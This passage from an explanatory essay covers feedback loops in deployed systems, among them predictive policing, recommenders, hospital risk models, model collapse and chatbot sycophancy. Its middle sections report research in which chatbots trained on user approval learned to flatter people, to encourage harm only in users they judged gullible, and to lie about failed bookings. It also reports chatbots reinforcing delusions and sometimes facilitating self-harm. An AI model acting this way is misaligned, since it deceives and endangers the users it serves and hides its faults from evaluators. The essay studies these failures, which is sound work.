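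This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately change who was arrested compared with an analyst's map, but it is little evidence about whether a feedback loop would develop. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't look at where patrols concentrate after long use. The design would also have hidden a slow drift, because the two methods took turns in the same divisions, and an incident recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map the following week. The trial also didn't test the kind of data that makes the urn run away, because it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

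The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts that journalists had found on an unsecured server. The forecasts were for 38 American law enforcement agencies. Four of them were forecasting drug crimes, although PredPol's chief executive said the company advised clients against including offences that depend on officers' discretion. One police chief couldn't recall any such advice. Including these crimes took the software outside the use its supplier said it recommended, and strengthened the feedback loop.

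The same investigation found that forecasts were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In the 11 cities that supplied arrest records, places with many forecasts also tended to have high arrest rates. A runaway loop would produce that pattern, but so would an algorithm that simply reproduced a pattern that already existed. At one housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, PredPol issued 2,900 forecasts in 29 months. Local incidents and emergency calls fed the algorithm, but the deputy police chief said officers were there because of separate programmes, not the software.

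The forecasts can hardly have driven a feedback loop in Plainfield, New Jersey, because officers there ignored them. Plainfield was the only one of the 38 agencies to provide more than a few days of data on officers' visits. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officers visited 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidental. The forecasts were also nearly useless, as fewer than 100 of the 23,631 that the journalists tested matched a reported crime of the right type.

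Selective observation would continue without the software if police returned to older methods such as hot spots policing, in which analysts send patrols to areas with many recorded crimes. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review from July 2026, counts this approach among the best-supported in criminology. Semsar and colleagues simulated hot spots policing and predictive policing in Baltimore for 300 days and found feedback loops in both. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method in a longer run. In some cases the loop pushed patrols towards White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. The direction depends on what is in a city's records when the loop starts.

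### What became of the systems

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief gave the cost during the pandemic as the reason (The Next Web, *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*, 2020). Chicago had already ended its "heat list", which scored people rather than places, in 2019 after its police inspector general questioned whether it worked (Thomas, *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, 2024). PredPol's owner, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a rival, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it hadn't bought any of the crime prediction code.

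Police still use forecasts to direct patrols. SoundThinking says use of its own patrol-direction tool has more than doubled. The EU's AI Act bans some predictions about individuals but, as Thomas notes, does not restrict geographic forecasting. In August 2025 the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime map for England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. People the police already watch generate more of this data, so the designers face the problem the urn model describes.

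In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report about US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass their findings to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they stop, so if the units treat successful searches as confirmation that their analysis works, they will learn nothing about similar drivers whom officers didn't stop.

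### Items that a recommender stops showing

A recommender has the same gap in its records, and the gap makes some mistakes last longer than others. Suppose a site tries out two videos on 20 viewers each, then always shows the one with the better click rate. In the long run, video A would get clicks from 11% of viewers and video B from 10%. But in the trial, by chance, A gets one click, or 5%, while B gets two, or 10%. A video with A's true rate gets at most one click from 20 viewers about a third of the time. The site now shows only B. Its estimate for B becomes more accurate as more people see the video and stays near 10%, while its estimate for A remains at 5% because nobody sees A again.

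If chance had made A look too good instead, the site would have shown A, collected more data and corrected the mistake. The site therefore tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Over a large catalogue, this narrows what the site offers, even if its users' tastes never change. New items and items for small audiences are affected most, because they have the fewest early trials.

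This is consistent with Hardt's result that retraining eventually ranks by quality despite strong feedback, because his theorem assumes that deployment never removes any kind of item from the data entirely. The model may make an item rare, but some viewers must still see it. The theorem also uses exact averages, so no video can do badly by chance. A site with millions of videos and a few places on the screen violates both assumptions. The quality signal still exists, but the site doesn't collect it for items it has dropped.

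A narrow log is also weak evidence that a user's interests are narrow. A reader who likes football and gardening equally, but sees only football articles, will leave a record of football clicks. An analyst might conclude that the recommender has narrowed the reader's interests, when it has narrowed only the choice of articles. Simulations of polarisation can't show whether recommenders change users' tastes, because researchers decide in advance how much each recommendation shifts a user's taste, as Pagan and colleagues did. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what readers see and then measure something outside the feed, such as their answers to a survey.

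### Treatments that erase or confirm a prediction

In medicine, the missing data are the outcomes of treatments patients didn't get. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples. A hospital may use a model to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge and offer extra follow-up care to those at high risk. If the care works, the predicted readmissions don't happen. A mortality model can instead make its predictions come true, because doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life-saving treatment.

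A hypothetical example illustrates how the first case affects an evaluation. A hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 40% would be readmitted without follow-up and 10% with it, and 1,000 low-risk patients, of whom 15% would be readmitted without follow-up. The model correctly forecasts the rates without follow-up, 40% and 15%, and the hospital follows up with every patient whose forecast is above 20%. At the end of the year, the recorded readmission rates are 10% in the high-risk group and 15% in the low-risk group.

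A common measure of performance is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had a higher score than one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Without any follow-up, this model would have scored 0.66. On the hospital's actual records it scores 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Yet using the model prevented 300 readmissions, and its measured performance would fall further if the follow-up worked better.

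A model retrained on these records predicts a 10% risk for the high-risk patients, which is below the threshold, so the hospital stops following them up. Their readmission rate goes back to 40%. The next retraining raises the forecast to 40% and the follow-up resumes, so the group gets this care only in alternate years. As in the earlier example of an abrupt response, no forecast in the cycle matches the outcome it produces.

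Fybish and Susnjak add that patients who know a high score brings extra care might exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview, which would distort the inputs as well as the outcomes.

The mortality model's failure is more dangerous because the model appears accurate. Suppose it forecasts a 90% risk of death for 100 patients, of whom 60 would die with full treatment. The doctors withdraw treatment, and 95 die. An evaluator compares 90% with 95% and concludes that the model is accurate, or perhaps slightly optimistic. Retraining raises the forecast to 95%, where it stays because it matches the observed death rate. The model has contributed to 35 extra deaths. As with the bank whose forecast caused half of its defaults, the hospital can't find the error in its own records, but records from a second hospital that kept treating such patients would show it.

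A hospital can avoid part of the problem by recording who received which treatment and training the model to predict patients' outcomes without treatment. For the readmission model, this means comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. If the hospital follows up every patient above the threshold, no similar untreated patients exist, and the model has to extrapolate from the low-risk group. Records from before the model was introduced can help as long as patients and treatments stay much the same.

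What counts as a good prediction is also disputed. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes between welcoming a prediction's influence when its effects are good and trying to cancel that influence out. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits. For the readmission model, at least, cancelling the influence would defeat the purpose, because the hospital wants to prevent the readmissions the model predicts. The hospital should judge the model by how many readmissions it prevents, even though preventing them makes the forecasts wrong.

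### Language models trained on generated text

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text. When developers train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, they are using only a sample of what the earlier model could have produced. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among the studies showing that repeating this process can cause model collapse, in which models lose parts of the original distribution or degenerate in other ways.

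A rare word shows how the loss can happen. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and each model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by the model before it. The chance that the word doesn't appear in the first sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can write it. If it appears twice, its frequency doubles. Gains and losses balance on average, but only a loss to zero is permanent, and after ten rounds the word has disappeared in about 84% of cases. The same asymmetry affects real models, but they lose rare material much more slowly because they learn from far more text and can generalise to words they've rarely seen.

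Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in his analysis. Under those conditions, a model trained only on its predecessor's output doesn't change. The harm in a closed chain therefore comes from finite samples and imperfect training, whose errors accumulate when nothing from outside corrects them.

One objection to the collapse result is that developers normally keep their original data. Hardt cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who found that accumulating real data can stabilise the loop. In the word-counting example, suppose the developer keeps the original 1,000 human words and adds 1,000 generated words each round. If the rare word was in the original text, it can't vanish, because those occurrences stay in the pool. The new batch makes up half of the pool after the first round, then a third, then a quarter, so each new sampling error has less influence. The total variance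 these errors add can never exceed 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64 times the variance of a single sample. If each batch replaced the last, ten rounds would add nearly ten times the variance of a single sample.

Keeping the original data prevents most of the drift, but it doesn't repair errors that were there from the start. For that, the developer needs fresh human text. If P* is the distribution of human text, P(t) the model's distribution after t rounds, and λ the share of generated text in each new training set, Hardt shows that

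P(t+1) − P* = λ·(P(t) − P*)

If no old data is kept and each round's training set is 90% generated and 10% fresh, the remaining error still shrinks by a tenth each round. The error also goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if the share shrinks as fast as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error only falls toward half its original size.

Keeping all the data slows this repair, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. When a developer adds r units of human text and g units of generated text every round and discards nothing, the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−r/(r+g)), where t is the number of rounds. With equal amounts, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. When human text is only a tenth of each batch, it takes about ten billion times as many. A large archive therefore helps prevent the loss of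 rare material but also preserves old mistakes. To retain rare material and still correct mistakes quickly, a developer would have to keep the human text and discard the generated text.

By July 2026 Hardt had concluded that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when generated data are abundant. Collapse is therefore probably not inevitable for developers who keep their human text and continue to collect more. But this depends on knowing which text is human. If the "fresh" text that a developer collects from the web already includes unlabelled model output, r is smaller than the developer believes, and the correction is weaker. The developer then treats the model's errors as human writing, much as PredPol's formula treats an incident that an officer found because of its forecast the same as a resident's report.

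## Loops through users' approval and beliefs

Developers can make a similar mistake with their users' opinions. When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, the developer may treat the rating as independent evidence of quality and train the next version on it, although the chatbot's own answer prompted the rating. Even without retraining, an answer may change what the user believes and therefore what they type next, and this loop can repeat dozens of times in an evening.

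### Why approval rewards flattery

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write answers, scores them and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score is users' approval, accuracy matters only as far as users notice and like it. Suppose people show a chatbot business plans with a serious flaw. An honest critique gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them and warm praise gets one from 75%, so training shifts the model towards praise. Many who were praised might wish a year later that they'd had the critique, but training uses the ratings they gave on the day. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

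Users' approval of a chatbot can rise even when its answers do harm. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues showed in 2026 that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while making them trust and prefer the chatbot more. A developer who looks only at ratings would therefore see the sycophancy as an improvement.

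### An incentive to change the user

Flattery gives users what they already want, but a system can also score better by changing what they want, much as the exaggerated coin forecast made its own target easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm would improve its score this way. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

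Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether an algorithm responds to it. A recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever the remaining ones would be easier to predict. But if training rewards each recommendation only for its immediate result, the algorithm isn't rewarded for making its later audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and show that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can make the algorithm respond to it.

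In the simplest test, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The best honest prediction is 0 for each. But if the algorithm predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes the expected squared error on the first, which equals its variance, σ². Manipulation therefore reduces the total expected error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

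Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each step reduces only the current error. Without changing the measure of success, Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several copies of the algorithm and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to predict above 0.5 had smaller errors by the time of the comparison, so they were more likely to be copied, and many runs ended in manipulation. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

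As a remedy, they rotated the copies through separate environments so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The result matters for chatbots because developers also select between versions. A company that tests several versions on its users and keeps the best-liked one is comparing results after the users have had time to change.

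### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each cycle, the chatbot talked with simulated users, another language model supplied their ratings, and a training step made approved answers more likely. The updated chatbot then produced the next cycle's conversations. There were 128,000 starting prompts in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles:

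- Therapy-style talk: the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence.
- Bookings: when the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, the chatbot claimed success or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- Advice: it left out the drawbacks of a harmful act that a user was considering.
- Politics: it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

In these runs, the chatbot could win over every simulated user by harmful means, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the background information in the prompt, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

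Such a small share is enough because a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can treat the 2% differently without losing approval among the other 98%. Its average approval then rises by 2% of the gain per susceptible user. A smaller share weakens the incentive but never removes it. In the main experiment, the background information portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on this cue.

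Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data helped little in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the training data. Using a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but the borderline conversations that passed it could still teach the chatbot to behave harmfully. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

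Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original, probably because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Safety data improved the test scores but didn't fix the therapy chatbot.

A language model played all the users, so these experiments show what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues also describe the advice setting as unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in the larger Gemma-2 models, so the results aren't limited to one small model.

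### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users, many of whom were trying to make it misbehave, got it to post racist messages. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Ordinary, well-meant ratings had probably helped make that version worse.

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the use of recent data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial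 alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

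The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded. If a model has learned to flatter people for approval, a test that counts approval will record the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when A/B results are good.

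OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports that the company retrained the model without the new reward, so how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The case also covers only one pass through the loop, from users' ratings to a more sycophantic model, so it can't show whether training on reactions to that model would have increased the sycophancy further.

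### People who learn an AI's bias

Users can pick up a model's errors even when its weights stay fixed. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, through experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

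Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgements, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of 50 people then judged 300 arrays each. After each judgement they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before this stage, but chose it 56.3% of the time on average during it and 61.4% in the final block. These figures count only their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that array, so they had learned the bias and weren't just deferring to the classifier.

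The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the most accurate strategy is to answer "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on such labels, it did so. When they trained it on correct labels after switching 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. The participants' labels were right only 63% of the time, and training on them produced a bias of 15 points.

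When people learned from other people's answers instead, they did not amplify the bias, and neither did those who interacted with them. When participants were told that the classifier was another person, their bias still grew, but by less. So the effect comes partly from the classifier's larger and more consistent error and partly from people's attitude to AI.

The first group's bias was 3.1 points, and the last group's final bias was 11.4 points. If someone had trained the next classifier on those final answers, the loop would have multiplied the bias by about 3.7 in one round. Nobody ran that second round in this experiment, and the bias could not grow beyond 50 points. Without the AI, people had tended to correct the error. The first group's "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones. The biased classifier reversed that tendency. An accurate AI improved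 people's judgement, so the harm depended on the error already in the system.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

A conversation about someone's own ideas has no answer key to check against and may last for weeks. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, both on the chatbot's advice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite press reports of his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) and ask whether a perfectly rational person could follow a similar path.

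Their model concerns one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 60% sure of something, she asserts it 60% of the time.
2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π the bot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports her stated opinion, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random.
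4. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence.

The bot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. She begins undecided. A spiral counts as catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

Suppose she assumes that the bot is always impartial. Each reply then multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so she reaches 99% once misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by 12. If q is her current belief in the falsehood, the probability that the next reply misleads her is

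π·q + (1 − π)·0.4

A sycophantic reply misleads the user whenever she has just stated the falsehood, and an impartial reply misleads her 40% of the time. If π is the probability that a reply is sycophantic and q is her belief in the falsehood, the overall chance of a misleading reply exceeds one half when q is above 0.4 + 0.1/π, which is 52.5% for π = 0.8. One misleading reply at the start raises her belief from 50% to 60%, so the next reply is more likely to strengthen the error than to weaken it. If the first reply is accurate, the same process pushes her towards the truth.

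Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations when π was 1. They also tested a bot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero, so the feedback did harm beyond that of the false claims alone.

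Next, they limited the bot to true statements but let it choose which of the two pieces of evidence to mention. Spirals became less common but didn't stop. With π = 0.8, the tipping point rises to about 76%, and passing it takes three misleading replies instead of one. This protection depends on the bot having few facts to choose from. The bot can find a fact that supports the falsehood 64% of the time with two pieces of evidence and 99.4% of the time with ten, so with ten, a strictly truthful bot would mislead a trusting user almost as easily as one that invents things.

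The last version of the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is (π) from its replies. She spirals much less often. She can detect very sycophantic bots, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spirals significantly more often than with an impartial bot. If the bot also makes only true statements, its bias is harder to notice, and it misleads her more often than a bot that makes things up.

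This last effect has a ceiling, however. A reasoner who understands the bot's strategy and updates correctly is wrong at most 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over the values of π she considers possible, therefore can't exceed about 1%. The high rates come from the user who wrongly believes the bot is impartial, so "ideal" in the paper's title describes only how she handles evidence. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use a product. They also note that Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

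This user gets all her evidence from the bot. Talking to friends or reading a newspaper would give her evidence that doesn't depend on her stated opinion, and would make a spiral less likely. The model fits best when someone has withdrawn from other people.

### Chat logs from people who reported delusions

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2026) argues that chatbots' tendencies and people's cognitive biases can reinforce each other, strengthening false beliefs and deepening isolation. Researchers have begun to look for this in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

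A language model labelled every message for 28 features, such as claims that the chatbot was sentient. In a checked sample, its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages.

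When either the user or the chatbot sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long. These messages may have kept users talking, or users who were already deeply engaged may have been more likely to write them. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

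Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used essentially the same logs to ask who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and the effect fades with every turn. They estimated the influence of each side on the other and on its own later messages:

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average contribution (log-odds) |
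|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A contribution of 1.09 nearly triples the odds. Removing the chatbot's influence on the person made the model fit the logs significantly worse, as expected if influence ran in both directions. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker and longer-lasting.

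Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going. Its consistency with its own earlier messages contributed more than either side's influence on the other, which suggests that a chatbot must be able to recover from a bad answer as well as avoid one. But the chatbots' self-influence exceeded the people's mostly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% for the people. The half-lives of the two self-influences were almost equal.

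### Whether the chatbots caused the delusions

These logs can't show how often chatbots harm people, because many participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The two analyses share nearly all their data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Timing doesn't establish cause either. Mehta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's messages help predict what the person writes next, beyond what the person's own history predicts. A developing manic episode might produce the same pattern if the user's messages became more extreme and the chatbot happened to pick up the theme first. An experiment could rule this out, but inducing long delusional episodes would be unethical.

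People may also seek out these conversations because they are already becoming ill. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) makes this argument and adds that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, clinics should be seeing many more cases. A low number of cases is evidence against a strong effect on most users, but it doesn't rule out a rare one. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs could have triggered his episode, but the chatbot may still have made it worse or harder to treat.

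Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) used hospital records rather than recruiting through a support group. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. They classed 18 of these as cases in which the chatbot amplified existing symptoms and only 3 as new symptoms in previously healthy people.

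Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a higher share than among patients whose chatbot use was harmless. The early phase of the illness may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot's agreement, or more inclined to seek it. The count of 28 is probably too low because it includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in their notes. Twenty-four of the interactions were documented after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were also growing.

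OpenAI's own estimate is much larger, but it includes users with possible signs of psychosis or mania whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recounts that in 2025 OpenAI reported such signs in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a June 2026 review, concluded that no reported case had established that a chatbot caused a delusion. That is still a fair reading of the evidence. The case for amplification is stronger, since randomised conditions in the face experiment changed people's judgement, and the chat logs and hospital records are consistent with something similar happening to existing delusions. Nobody has shown how large that effect is in people who are ill.

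### Measurements and remedies in 2026

In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned logs from 18 of these users into a test for other models. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another model judge its reply. The newer GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o:

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
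| Delusional content | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or close personal bond | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 6.7% | under 1% |

Newer and larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4-turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 more of the earlier messages before a conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Safety tests that use short conversations may therefore miss the risk to the people who use a chatbot most. The test's figures for GPT-4o may also be lower than the rates in real use. In the original logs, which came mostly from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies contained delusional content. That rate was higher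 than in the test partly because the researchers had picked out harmful passages, but perhaps also because the test left out features such as memory.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated 4,200 conversations with six models. Each simulated user became more distressed over 16 turns, and each user with a delusion had a matching user without one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models.

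When asked, the weaker models identified distress about equally well with and without a delusion, but they often didn't act on it. One of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in 37.2% of its replies to users at risk of harm who had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when the same distress came with one. Among the open models, suggestions of help were less common after longer runs of replies that accepted a delusional premise. Comforting the user didn't have this specific effect, so a chatbot can respond kindly to someone's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it.

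Aquilina and colleagues then tried several prompting remedies on the four open models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared when the user had a delusion. Asking for a summary of the conversation first made the models suggest help less often. The most effective remedy was to have the model judge whether the user was delusional and then write guidance for its own reply. This reduced agreement with delusions, but it relied on poor judgements. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones.

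Both tests measure how a chatbot responds to a troubled person but not how much its response changes that person, so neither measures the loop gain of a conversation. DelusionEval never passes a model's reply back to the user. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* respond to each reply, but their distress follows a fixed schedule whatever the chatbot writes.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages, so the chatbot no longer tends to stay consistent with the mistakes it made in them, but the person's beliefs remain. One participant in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several later conversations. A memory feature could carry material over automatically, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

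## Agents that act on the results of their own actions

Someone who pastes old messages into a new chat still reads each reply before the next round begins. With an agent, a program passes the result of each action straight back to the model, which chooses the next action without waiting for a person to read the result. Agents can therefore correct many of their own mistakes without help, but they can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

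### One round of an agent's work

Suppose a company asks an agent to find and correct mismatched records in its accounts. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the task and the history of earlier steps, and reasons about what to try next.
2. It requests a tool, such as a database query, and the program around the model runs that tool.
3. The tool returns a result or an error.
4. The program adds the request and the result to the history.
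5. The program starts another round or stops.

The agent's history of actions and results carries the loop's state from one round to the next. In a good run, the loop is damping, so the remaining error shrinks each round. If the agent's first correction fixes 35 of 40 mismatched records, the next query returns the other 5, and the agent works on those until none remain. A run goes wrong when the results stop bringing the agent closer to its goal but still prompt another round.

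Retrying after an error is sensible if the cause is temporary, such as a busy server, but each failure makes a temporary cause less likely. If 1% of tasks contain a permanent fault that makes every attempt fail, and attempts at all other tasks fail 10% of the time, then the chance of a permanent fault is about 9% after one failure, 50% after two, and 91% after three. After three failures, most further retries will also fail and only add expense.

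They also become more expensive, because the history grows. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program sends it the whole history every time. If the history starts with h tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text) and each round adds m more, then n rounds send

n·h + m·n(n−1)/2

tokens in total. With h = 2,000 and m = 1,000, ten rounds send 65,000 tokens and a hundred rounds send 5.15 million, about 79 times as many. In the notation for loop gain, the history has a gain of exactly 1 and grows by d = m each round. The total cost grows faster than the history because every round pays again for everything before it.

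The last step, deciding whether to continue, is often the weakest. Many programs continue as long as the model calls tools and stop when it writes an answer. If the model called another tool with a fixed probability p each round, the average run would last 1/(1−p) rounds, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. In reality, the probability depends on what has already happened in the run. The chatbots in the delusion logs tended to stay consistent with their own earlier messages, and a long record of failed attempts may similarly make an agent more likely to try again.

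### Loops that nothing is certain to end

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tools, other agents or workflow steps without an effective termination condition. The repeated steps must also use resources or add to the stored state. A loop counts as a failure if nothing in the program guarantees that it will end, even if it eventually stops.

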